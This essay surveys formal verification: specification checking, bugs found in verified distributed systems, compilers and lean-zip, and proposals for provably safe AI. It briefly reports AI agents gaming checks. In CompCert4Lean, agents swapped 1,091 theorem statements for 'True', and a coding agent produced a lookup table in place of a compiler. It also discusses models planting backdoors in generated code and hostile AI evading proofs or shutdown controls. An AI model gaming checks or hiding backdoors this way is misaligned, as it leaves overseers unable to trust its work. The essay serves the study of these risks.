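Comparing a specification with the original request can reveal requirements that the specification leaves out. But a person or model who has already read "sort a list" may assume that a specification describes sorting when it requires only that the output be in order, not that it contain the same items as the input. The claimcheck tool tries to avoid this by having one AI model translate the specification into English without seeing the request, then having another compare the translation with the request.

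For example, the request might be to remove the first element of a list, but the specification equates the result with the elements from position 0 up to but not including position length − 1. The first model describes the result as everything except the last element, and the second detects that the wrong end was removed.

Amster and Baker tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages. The pairs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, came from 62 textbook programs. In 182 of these pairs, someone had deliberately altered the request or the specification so that they no longer matched. All 182 still passed verification, which shows that the verifier doesn't detect such errors. The result doesn't show how common they are, because the benchmark's designers required the altered pairs to pass. Another benchmark, vericoding, gives a rough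 idea. Amster and Baker report that its creators read their own specifications and found about a tenth too weak and another sixth badly translated from the task.

Amster and Baker included more than a thousand specifications rewritten without changing their meaning, so that a judge could not score well merely by noticing an edit. They scored each method by averaging the share of good specifications it accepted and the share of faulty ones it caught.

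| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq (formerly Coq) | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Hiding the request seems to help. When the first model could see it, the share of faulty specifications caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. But most of claimcheck's advantage comes from accepting more good specifications. Compared with one model that had the list, claimcheck caught slightly more faulty specifications in Dafny (94.5% versus 92.3%) and fewer in Lean (88.4% versus 95.9%). Anyone worried mainly about a dangerous program passing verification might prefer the single model for Lean. Claimcheck's advantage may also shrink as models improve. A stronger judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored between 91.4 and 94.8 when it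 was just shown both texts, and a version of claimcheck added at most 3.9 points.

The comparison can only reveal differences between the specification and the written request. If the request doesn't mention running time, a specification that omits it will still match. Another way to check a specification is to look for absurd programs that meet it. Amster and Baker describe a system, AlphaVerus, that does this automatically by trying to write a trivial program that passes. For the faulty sorting specification, it would only need to find the program that returns an empty list.

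### Asking what the user meant

Some requests have more than one reasonable reading. Lahiri gives the example of removing duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. One user might want [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, and another might want [1, 3, 4], without any number that occurred more than once. A language model will usually pick one reading and write plausible code for it. Verification can't show that the user meant the other reading, because only the user knows which one they meant.

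Lahiri proposes a research programme called intent formalization, which aims to turn informal requests into specifications that a computer can check, and to involve the user where the request is unclear. The specifications could take several forms, depending on how much reliability the user needs:

- **Tests** settle individual cases, as TiCoder's questions to developers do.
- **Contracts checked while the program runs** state what must be true of every result, and raise an alarm when a result breaks them. In one experiment, contracts written by language models caught about one in eight real bugs in a collection of Java projects.
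- **Contracts for formal verification** allow a proof that covers every input.
- **Domain-specific languages** can describe the task so completely that a tool generates the code from the description. A system called 3DGen has produced verified readers for 20 network data formats in this way.

The programme also needs a way to evaluate the specifications. Suppose a function should find the elements that two lists have in common. For [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] the right answer is [2, 3]. A specification that rejects this answer is too strict. To find out whether it is too lax, one can change the answer, for instance to an empty list, and check whether the specification still accepts it. (Lahiri calls a specification "sound" if it isn't too strict, while Agarwal and colleagues use the word for one that isn't too lax.)

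A check of this kind exposed an error in a specification that GPT-4 had written for finding the elements common to two lists. The specification required that every element of the result occur in both lists and that no element appear twice. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but an empty list meets both conditions even when the lists share elements. The corrected version requires an element to be in the result exactly when it is in both lists.

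Most of the evidence for intent formalization comes from small, self-contained problems. Lahiri acknowledges that it is unclear what a contract should specify for a program that trains a machine learning model, or one that responds to events as they arrive. Each question a tool asks takes up the user's time, so the tool has to find the few that matter most. Users may not know the answer if they have never considered the case.

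### Is the specification easier to check than the code?

This effort is worthwhile if people can check the specification instead of the program. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (Farchi, 2026) makes the case with an AI-written simulation of bank transfers. One requirement is that no transfer may change the total amount of money in all the accounts. The program grew from 106 lines to 265 when Farchi added scheduled and recurring transfers, but the requirement and its proof stayed the same. Someone who has checked the requirement doesn't need to check it again when the code changes.

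A short requirement can leave out a lot, though. A program that refuses every transfer also keeps the total constant, as does one that sends all the money to the wrong customer. Farchi's full specification therefore describes what a transfer should do. When an AI model translated it into formal notation, it left out the condition that an account must belong to the user named in the transfer, so the specification allowed one customer to spend another's money. The proof about the total still worked because the money only moved between accounts. Farchi found the omission by reviewing the specification. He also points out that there is no proof that the code follows the specification. His simulation checks the total as it runs, but he relies on the AI for the rest.

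Checking the specification saves the most work when a program's task is easy to specify but hard to carry out. Two conditions specify the output of any program that sorts numbers, whether it is a few lines for beginners or thousands of lines tuned for speed. But reading those conditions is a different task from reading code, because the reader has to imagine bad programs that would meet them. The participants at Lincoln Laboratory found a similar task very difficult with rules for robots.

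For simple tasks, the specification can be harder to check than the program. Nair and colleagues print a benchmark's reference specification for adding two numbers, *x* and *y*. It requires that some number *r* exist such that, if the program returns *r*, then *r* − *x* − *y* = 0. Nair and colleagues read this as requiring the program to return *x* + *y*, but every program that returns a number meets it, because any *r* the program doesn't return satisfies the "if" statement. The formula should have "and" instead of "if". The intended program, *x* + *y*, is much easier to check.

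## Bugs found in formally verified software

A faulty specification is only one way for a verified program to go wrong, because a proof covers only part of what happens when the program runs. Suppose a concert hall sells tickets online. A short function takes the number of tickets sold so far and a new order, and either returns the new total or refuses the order. Its developers have proved that the total never exceeds 500. But the function can't receive orders or remember anything by itself. It depends on several other things, and a mistake in any of them could oversell the hall. From the function outward, they are:

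1. The specification sets the limit at 500. If the hall has only 450 seats, the function can sell 50 tickets too many and still meet it.
2. The connecting code receives orders over the network, passes them to the function and saves the total to disk. If it restores an old total after a power cut, the function will sell some seats twice.
3. The compiler translates the function into machine instructions. A mistake in the translation could reverse the comparison with 500.
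4. The runtime supplies memory and other services while the program runs, with the help of the operating system and the hardware. If it overwrites the total with other data, the function will start from a wrong number.
5. The checker decides whether the proof is valid, and scripts run the checker and report the result. If they report success after the checker has crashed, there may be no valid proof at all.

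Specifications can be wrong even when AI agents write a program and prove everything they set out to prove about it. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a collection of security programs that agents wrote in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with tools for proof. One program implements FrodoKEM, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key. It includes a routine that packs the bits of a message into a list of numbers. The agents' version always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest variant of FrodoKEM. Every proof succeeded, and the program passed the tests for the smallest variant. Only tests with known answers for the larger variants exposed the mistake.

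Proof can also help find such faults. AI agents searched the 43 verified software projects in the benchmark *Vero* (2026) for specifications they could prove defective, and found 38 defects in nine of the projects. Three were in a project that stores values under keys. No program could have satisfied its specifications, because they applied to every possible way of comparing two keys, including nonsensical ones.

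### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system can store copies of the same data on several servers so that the service keeps running when one of them fails. The servers follow a protocol, which is a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent even if the network loses, delays or repeats messages. These protocols are notoriously difficult to implement correctly.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes whose developers had verified the code that carries out the protocol.

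| System | What it implements | Size | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | MultiPaxos, a protocol for agreeing on the order of changes | 34,000 lines of Dafny and C# | 4 |
| Verdi | Raft, another protocol for the same purpose | 54,000 lines of Coq and OCaml | 8 |
| Chapar | two protocols ensuring that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause | 20,000 lines of Coq and OCaml | 4 |

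The researchers read the code and specifications and listed assumptions that might be false. They also ran the systems with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program random or hostile inputs. Their fuzzer repeated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious operating system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They spent more than eight months on this and searched specifically for protocol mistakes.

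| Location | Bugs | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting code | 11 | servers crashed, stopped responding, lost data or returned wrong results |
| Specification | 2 | a wrong program could pass verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | two could make a wrong program appear verified, and one stopped the verifier from working |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

One of the bugs in the connecting code could make Verdi lose data. A Verdi server records each change in a log on its disk. After every 1,000 changes, it writes a snapshot of all its data and empties the log. The code erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so if the server crashed between these two steps, the data was lost. The fix is to write the new snapshot first. The proof about Raft could not have revealed this bug, because it relied on the assumption that the disk would keep what the server had saved.

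Another bug let a client slip extra commands into a request. Verdi separated commands with line breaks but did not check for line breaks inside the name of the requested item. If the name contained one, the server carried out two commands where the client had apparently sent a single command. It also sent two replies, so later replies no longer matched the requests. A client that asked for the first item received the value of the second.

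One of the eleven bugs caused a crash in code that came from the verified part. After a Verdi server has been down, another server runs a function to work out which changes it missed. The function calls itself once for each missing change, and each call uses some of a memory area called the stack. If the returning server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the stack overflowed and the helping server crashed. The returning server could then crash the others in the same way. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not cover how much memory it would need. Fonseca and colleagues count this among the connecting-code bugs because the memory limit came from the environment the function ran in.

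### Seven lines that nobody had to write

The bug in IronFleet's specification was that it did not require the servers to ignore repeated requests. If a client asks the servers to add 1 to a counter and the network delivers the request twice, IronFleet recognises the second copy and ignores it, so the counter goes up by only 1. But when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. They also combined IronFleet's specification with the counter's, and proved that the combined specification allowed a single operation to leave the counter at any value.

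IronFleet's developers did not regard this as a bug. They already knew that the specification allowed repeated execution, and thought an application could filter out duplicates itself. They added a comment to make this clear. Fonseca and colleagues replied that applications generally expect such a library to execute each request exactly once. The running program did so, but the proof did not guarantee that it would still do so after later changes.

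The other specification bug was in one of Chapar's example clients. The client was supposed to check that if a post announcing a new photo is visible, the photo is visible too. Instead, it checked that the post was not empty, which was already established, so the check could never fail.

The most serious bug in the verification tools was in the program that built IronFleet. This build program ran the verifier on each file and searched its output for the number of errors. If the prover, the component that searches for proofs, crashed, the verifier still printed its usual line with the number of errors, followed by a message about the crash. The build program stopped reading at the usual line, which showed no errors, so when the prover crashed it would approve any program, including one that asserted something false.

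The researchers noticed this because incompatible libraries made the prover in IronFleet's public release crash. They fixed the build program by making it look for the crash message first. Two of the bugs could make a wrong program appear verified, and neither was in the part of the tools that reasons about proofs.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. A verified component can violate its intended properties only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or verifier contains another that happens to hide it. Connecting code lacks this protection, so a single mistake is enough to cause a bug. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three systems, and the researchers found no bugs in its connecting code.

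The parts where the study found bugs usually total only a few hundred lines, so an engineer could read all of them in an afternoon. The study also includes a set of tests that focuses on these parts and detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

### A compression library that AI agents proved

Experts put a great deal of work into the proofs in those three systems. In February 2026, Lean's chief architect, de Moura, announced lean-zip, a verified program for which AI had done nearly all of the work (*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura, 2026). His colleague Kim Morrison had used Claude to convert zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean with minimal human guidance. Claude wrote the code, ran zlib's existing tests on it and proved theorems about it.

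Its main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing the result gives back the original data. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible 1,000-byte inputs, and the theorem covers them all.

The one-gigabyte limit is there because Claude's proof needed a bound on how long the calculation could run. One gigabyte was enough for the proof, and the limit has nothing to do with compression. Lean (2026) has since presented a version in which the caller chooses the limit.

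This theorem would also hold for a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged. The evidence that lean-zip uses zlib's format comes from the tests. The theorem also doesn't cover what the decompressor does with files that lean-zip's compressor could not have produced, such as damaged files or ones crafted by an attacker.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post by kirancodes, describes testing lean-zip with this sort of file. kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation from the code and asked Claude to look for vulnerabilities. Without the theorems, Claude had no reason to assume that the search was hopeless. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, along with several tools for detecting memory errors, and wrote 48 hostile files based on known kinds of attack on zlib. The fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times.

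The tests found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is remarkable for a compression library, since the original zlib has had such errors for decades. However, the theorem about recovering the original data may have contributed little to this result. Claude attributed it to Lean's type system, which prevents many memory errors even in programs that have no theorems proved about them. The tests also found no memory errors originating in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which has no theorems.

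The search did turn up two other problems, a memory error in the Lean runtime and a crash in the archive reader.

The memory error came from an integer overflow. When a program asks for *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24, using the extra 24 for its own records. It calculated this sum as a 64-bit number, which starts again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. A ZIP archive can list a file size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, and adding 24 to that gives 23. The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes but read in data as if it had room for 18 quintillion. The extra data overwrote whatever was next in memory, and attackers can sometimes use such errors to take control of a program. Every version of Lean 4 had the fault until Lean (2026) fixed it in a release on 14 April. Lean also changed related calculations so that any similar overflow would stop the program.

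The crash had a simpler cause, which was that lean-zip's archive reader relied on the file sizes listed in an archive's header. It tried to allocate that much memory for each file without checking whether the archive was big enough to contain it. A 156-byte archive with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory. The standard *unzip* program compares the listed size with the archive's actual size first. The same check in lean-zip would also have prevented the hostile archive from triggering the fault in the runtime.

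### Did the proof fail?

Critics objected to the blog post's title because no proved claim had turned out to be false. They noted that the theorem still holds once the runtime is fixed, and that nobody had stated a theorem about the archive reader. One critic compared the title to finding a bug in a file that no test covers and then announcing that the test suite had "proved" there were no bugs.

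People who defended the title replied that users run the whole program, and that someone whose money is stolen through a memory error is harmed just as much when the error is in the runtime. The post itself states clearly where both bugs were. It concludes that a proof helps only with the questions somebody thought to raise, and only if the software underneath it is sound.

They agree about the facts, so the dispute is mostly about how people will interpret "verified". Someone who uses lean-zip to store and retrieve their own data can rely heavily on the theorem, but it doesn't cover the archive reader, which matters to anyone opening archives from strangers. De Moura's announcement may have encouraged the broader interpretation. In it, he contrasts testing, which provides confidence, with proof, which provides "a guarantee", and describes the conversion as proof that AI can turn production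 software into verified form. But he also gives the theorem in full, including its limit, and lists compilers and runtimes among the things that still need to be rebuilt with proofs.

A similar exchange followed the 2017 study. Someone posted the part of its summary that lists the bugs to a mailing list for safety engineers. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Faria (2017) replied with the part about the protocols. Faria argued that the proofs are still valuable despite the bugs, but that nobody can prove the "entire world", and a wrong assumption will eventually come to light.

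### Testing a verified compiler

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C program should. It matters to other verification projects because developers who prove a property of a C program need a compiler that preserves that property.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If one output differed from the rest, the compiler behind it was probably at fault. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

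The first mistranslation they found in CompCert involved this line:

```
return -1 <= (1 && x);
```

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, and −1 is less than either, so the line should return 1 for "true". CompCert's version returned 0 because it compared the numbers as if none could be negative. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which prepares the C program for the rest of the compiler. The proof did not cover the front end at the time. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to some of that code.

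Another problem was that CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor left out a size limit. Certain instructions have only 16 bits for an offset, which is not enough for a number as large as 44,432. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that cannot be encoded and still satisfy the theorem. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted.

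A compiler's middle stages rearrange a program to make it faster. Yang and colleagues found bugs in these stages in every compiler they tested except CompCert, whose middle stages had been proved correct. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they could not find any mistranslations, after about six years of processor time.

Later work found more faults outside CompCert's verified stages. After those stages, unverified code writes out the instructions as text. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes a bug in how this code handled an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. It sometimes wrote the inputs in the wrong order. With inputs 2, 3 and 4, the result should be 2 × 3 + 4 = 10, but swapping the first and last gives 4 × 3 + 2 = 14. The assembler can't catch this, since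 both instructions are valid. The bug persisted because CompCert uses the instruction only when a programmer explicitly asks for it. A fault in the code for copying blocks of memory also produced wrong programs without warning on four types of processor.

Monniaux and Boulmé also describe a subtler danger. Some of CompCert's instructions use certain registers, the processor's small storage slots, for temporary results, but the formal descriptions of several instructions omitted this. Apparently no wrong programs resulted, because CompCert never kept anything important in those registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that did and proved it correct, and the compiler would then have produced wrong code with all its proofs still valid. *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (2023) reports that testing has found bugs in CompCert's last stages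 and in its descriptions of instructions, so the researchers tested their own additions even though they had proofs.

*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents directed by one expert rebuilt the verified part of CompCert in Lean, completing all 4,908 proofs in about six weeks. The new version still relies on the old, unverified programs that read the C code and print the assembly code, and on a new unverified program that connects them to the Lean part.

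The project also showed how a proof can be valid but meaningless. The agents first translated the theorems without proving most of them, and in 1,091 cases they replaced the theorem's statement with "True". Lean accepts a proof of "True", and the translated files compiled normally. This could have left the project with over a thousand valid proofs that established nothing, but other agents noticed the problem when they compared the theorems with the originals, before most of the proof work began.

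### Faults in proof checkers

Everything so far assumes that the checker accepts only valid proofs. Checkers are programs too, and they have bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an estimate that people have found about one critical bug a year in Coq. Some of these bugs were in its kernel, the part that checks each finished proof.

They doubt that a bug in Coq has let a faulty optimisation into CompCert. Its developers were trying to write a correct compiler, and an honest mistake would be very unlikely to get past Coq through such a bug, especially if it also had to escape testing. This argument is less reassuring about a system that searches through many attempts for any proof the checker will accept. Such a search could come across a bug in the checker and exploit it, much as the coding agent that was asked for a compiler produced a lookup table instead.

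AI has also become good at finding these bugs. In July 2026 Lean (2026) fixed a fault in its kernel that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could have used the fault to get a false theorem accepted, but it did not affect the procedure Lean recommends for checking proofs from untrusted sources. The bug that Trail of Bits reported in September 2026, which let through the very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, was not in the kernel, according to its finders.

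One protection is to check a proof with several kernels written by different people in different languages. A false theorem would then have to pass every kernel's check. De Moura recommends this, and it is practical because a kernel needs only a few thousand lines of code. Extra kernels don't protect against bugs in the runtime or the connecting code, because they check only the proof.

### Verified and ordinary software compared

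For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues looked at a year of bug reports for four widely used, unverified distributed systems: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. They ignored minor bugs and sorted the rest by location.

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Storage on a single server | 230 |
| Management tools | 160 |
| Client libraries | 42 |
| Adding, removing or replacing servers | 32 |
| Handling of simultaneous operations | 24 |
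| Logs and snapshots | 21 |
| Communication | 17 |
| Protocol | 12 |
| Recovery after a failure | 8 |
| Configuration | 3 |

Each of the four unverified systems had at least one protocol bug, while the three verified systems had none. The researchers warn against comparing the total bug counts, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. The bugs were also found differently: users reported those in the unverified systems, whereas the researchers searched for bugs in the verified ones.

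Protocol bugs made up only about 2% of the reports in the table, while storage and management tools together accounted for just over 70%. A protocol bug can be especially harmful because it may leave servers with conflicting data, but a company that verified only the protocol would still have had to deal with nearly all of these reports.

A proof about a protocol's design protects a program even less if nobody has connected the proof to the code. Raft's design has a machine-checked proof, and hundreds of groups have written programs that follow it. Lim, of the testing company Antithesis, reports that the company found bugs in every implementation of Raft it tested, including HashiCorp Raft, which several widely used products rely on. Raft's design assumes that each server finishes one step before it starts the next, but HashiCorp's program saved time by handling some messages separately from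 its main sequence of steps. One of these messages could notify a server that it was no longer the leader while the server was still recording a client's request. The server then labelled the request as if it came from the new leader, and the copies of the data ended up different.

Verdi implements the same protocol, and its proof covers the code as well as the design. Fonseca and colleagues found no such bug in it. This suggests that verifying the code helped, though the comparison is not quite fair. Antithesis sells the testing tool that found the bugs, and it tested mature products with optimisations that research prototypes lack. The HashiCorp bug arose because a server did several things at once, which none of the three verified systems did. The verified systems may be reliable partly because their developers kept them simple enough to prove correct.

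Proofs have also taken a lot of work. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that seL4, a verified operating system kernel, has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof, or 19 lines of proof for each line of code. Updating the proofs after adding one feature took one person about a year. Donaldson moved from formal methods to fuzzing because fuzzing worked on programs with millions of lines, but he now thinks AI may make large proofs practical. CompCert4Lean supports this view. In 24 hours, GPT-6-astra improved the Lean version of CompCert so that the programs it compiles run 11.7% faster than those compiled by the original, and kept the main theorem intact.

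Compilers provide the fairest comparison because Yang and colleagues could test them all with the same kind of random programs. They reported 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two open-source compilers they tested most, including mistranslations even with optimisation turned off. In CompCert they found six mistranslations in the unverified front end, the missing limit on offsets and a handful of crashes. LLVM 2.4 mistranslated 7.5% of the random programs, but after its developers fixed many of the reported bugs, version 2.8 mistranslated only about 0.0002%. That is close to CompCert's record on these tests, but LLVM's users have no proof that its optimisations will work on kinds of programs that Csmith never generates.

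## Proposals to build safe AI from readable or provable code

Verifying a compiler protects people from mistakes in an ordinary program. Some researchers want comparable guarantees for AI systems, including systems more capable than the people who would have to trust them. Their proposals differ mainly in what people would still have to read, which might be the AI's own code, a model of the world, or just a specification and a proof checker.

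### Readable code from an untrusted author

The forum post *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* compares proofs with chess moves. Anyone can check a proof without trusting the mathematician who wrote it, but to know that a chess move is good, one has to trust the player or be good at chess. Much of what people want from advanced AI, such as business decisions and engineering designs, is more like the chess move. The post therefore suggests that a language model should write a readable program that chooses the moves. People would check the program and use it instead of the language model, which could stay opaque.

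The post's example is medical advice. Testers can make it unlikely that a language model will recommend homeopathy, but they can't try every prompt. With explicit rules, a reader might be able to establish that no input leads to such a recommendation. Suppose the program ends like this:

```
treatment = choose(patient)
if treatment is on the approved list:
    recommend treatment
otherwise:
    refer the patient to a doctor
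```

A reader who finds no homeopathic remedies on the list knows that the program will never recommend one, however complicated *choose* is. But the program could still recommend penicillin to someone allergic to it. To rule that out, the reader has to understand *choose*, which might contain thousands of rules.

The proposal only works if readable programs exist for the jobs people want done. The post's author doesn't know whether a readable program could run a company. The author argues that if none can, nobody will be able to fully interpret a neural network that runs a company either, because a full interpretation would amount to such a program. This is a fair reply to people who favor interpreting networks, but it doesn't make either approach more likely to succeed. A partial interpretation could also be useful where no readable program exists, for example by revealing that a network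 was lying.

One commenter doubted that a large set of special-case rules would be more robust than a trained model, since interesting tasks have many edge cases. The author had no counterexample, but thought the main problem with older symbolic systems was the labour they required. IBM's Watson, which answered quiz questions, took a large team four years, whereas many language models together might do the equivalent of 1,000 years of work in a weekend. But XCON's engineers struggled because its rules affected each other, and extra labour helps with that only if some of it goes into organising the rules.

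Another commenter defended a weaker version of the proposal, again using chess. A strong chess program has to value some features of a position merely because they tend to precede wins, so its play may have no full explanation. But language models could write 1,000 short functions that detect features such as three pawns in front of White's king. A neural network that evaluated positions using these functions could be smaller, which would leave less to interpret.

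The same commenter argued that writing and explaining a new program can't be harder than explaining an existing network, because anyone who can explain the network has both a program that does the job (the network itself) and an explanation of it. This is correct, but the new program only makes people safer if they use it instead of the network.

The language model might also hide something in the code. The author concedes that the model must be willing to write programs without undetectable backdoors, but expects this to be easier to achieve than making an independent AI agent safe, because writing software is a limited task that doesn't require lasting goals. However, the developers who worked with GenProg's patches apparently didn't notice that many were wrong, even though nobody had tried to deceive them.

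### Leaving the reading to a proof checker

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, would spare people from reading the code at all. Their plan has four steps:

1. A neural network learns to do a task.
2. An AI system turns what the network has learned into an ordinary program, either by writing the program directly or by analysing the inside of the network.
3. An AI system proves that the program meets a specification written by people with AI assistance.
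4. Hardware checks the proof, and refuses to run any program that doesn't have a valid one.

People need to understand only the specification and the proof checker, which AI is not allowed to write. Tegmark and Omohundro point to an existing checker that has about 300 lines of Python. The program and the proof can be any length. Learned abstractions without names, such as the functions that Stitch extracts, are an obstacle only if they appear in the specification.

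The plan also assumes that ordinary programs can do what neural networks do. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks are powerful because they are good at learning. A small change in a network's weights has a small, measurable effect on its results, which shows how to improve it, while a search through program text has no such guide. Once the network has found a good algorithm, they think, conventional software can run it just as efficiently. MIPS has extracted programs from networks, but only from small ones. Tegmark and Omohundro also worry that an AI may have to be at least as capable as a human to turn all of its own knowledge into code, so this safety method could arrive too late.

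They illustrate the hardware checks with a terrorist group that wants to use AI to make and release a virus. The AI that designs molecules would not produce a design without a proof that it was safe for humans. DNA synthesis machines and drones would also require proofs before operating, so the attack could fail at any stage. But somebody would have to define "safe for humans" precisely enough for a machine to check. Other rules are much easier to specify. A chip could require a constant supply of digital tokens that soon expire, so whoever issues the tokens could shut down the AI by withholding them.

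Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AGI, and base this claim on Gödel's completeness theorem. According to the theorem, if a statement is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. So if a system can't be proved safe, it is unsafe in some situation that fits the axioms, and a powerful hostile AI may find that situation.

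This argument is right in principle for a computer with a complete formal description. In practice, even a memory of 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible states, and the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find. The argument is weaker for machines that act in the physical world. A situation can fit the axioms and still be impossible, because the axioms leave out something that prevents it. The axioms can also wrongly exclude something that does happen, in which case a valid proof of safety offers no protection against it.

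### A dose that is safe in the model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore treat the description of the world as a separate component. Their framework develops ideas from the open agency architecture, a plan that Dalrymple published in 2022. A guaranteed safe system has three components besides the AI itself:

- **The world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
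- **The safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **The verifier** provides a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can establish what its outputs would do in the world model. People have to read that model and the specification rather than the network.

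Consider a pump that gives a patient 10 milligrams of a drug every hour. More than 50 milligrams in the body is dangerous. According to the world model, the body removes 20% of the drug between doses. If the patient has *x* milligrams just after one dose, they will have 0.8*x* + 10 just after the next. The patient starts with none, and if *x* is at most 50, the next amount is at most

0.8 × 50 + 10 = 50.

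So the amount never exceeds 50 milligrams, however long the treatment lasts. A machine can check this proof in an instant.

Now suppose that the patient has damaged kidneys and removes only 10% of the drug between doses.

| Dose | Milligrams in the model | Milligrams in this patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 24.4 | 27.1 |
| 5 | 33.6 | 41.0 |
| 7 | 39.5 | 52.2 |
| 20 | 49.4 | 87.8 |

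The seventh dose takes the patient over the limit. The pump works as designed and the theorem is still true, but the theorem is about a body that removes 20% of the drug, so it does not apply to this patient.

One of several answers Dalrymple and colleagues give to errors of this kind is to include a range of possibilities in the world model and require the proof to cover them all. If the body may remove as little as 5%, then by the same argument 2.5 milligrams an hour is safe, since 0.95 × 50 + 2.5 = 50. This protects the patient with damaged kidneys, but a typical patient will never have more than 12.5 milligrams in their body, which may be too little to help.

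Another answer is to account for the model's unreliability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is an hour and ε is 1 in 1,000, this lower bound is 97.6% for one day but only 49% for thirty days. The proof can't establish the value of ε. The formula also suits random hourly errors better than it suits a patient who always differs from the model.

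Dalrymple and colleagues also want to monitor the model while the system runs. Suppose a sensor measures the drug level in the patient's blood after every dose, and the pump stops if the level is more than 10% away from the prediction. In the patient with damaged kidneys, the level is 6% above the prediction after two doses and 11% above after three, so the pump stops at about 27 milligrams, well below the dangerous amount. This works if the sensor is accurate and it is safe to stop the drug.

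One could also prove something that is true whatever the state of the patient's kidneys, such as that the controller never orders more than 10 milligrams in an hour. But that proof covers only the dose, and this patient is harmed even though the dose stays within the limit. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a verifier without a world model can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs, while people usually care about the consequences.

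### How accurate can a world model be?

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models with a proof that they are consistent with the laws of physics rank above those. For the pump, pharmacologists would audit the model by checking the removal rate and everything it depends on. This seems feasible for one drug. The paper's own medical example is an AI that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatments. Its world model would have to describe the human body and any outside factors that contribute to disease.

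Some critics doubt that proofs can give strong guarantees about physical systems. In 2024, Andrew Dickson set out limits on verifying such systems. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised". Goertzel also suspects that any AI with such a proof would need far too much computing power to build.

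Dalrymple and colleagues reply that today's physics is accurate enough for many purposes. Current AI systems don't seem to depend on the unsolved problem of quantum gravity, and the specification can forbid a system from entering conditions where known theories might fail. They concede that even perfect physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn by observation. Similarly, the pump involves no new physics and fails because a number for one patient's kidneys is wrong.

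A broader objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor.
- The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans. If such an AI is possible, so are accurate world models.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

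The last reply seems right, and it matters in the pump example because a doctor can read the 20% figure and ask whom it applies to. The argument about dangerous AI is less convincing. Such an AI could have an accurate model in a form that no human could audit, and it would need only one plan that works, while a safety guarantee has to cover everything the system might do.

People are particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both readable and very accurate, and suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours instead. As with the pump, the more behaviours a model includes, the fewer actions the AI can prove safe.

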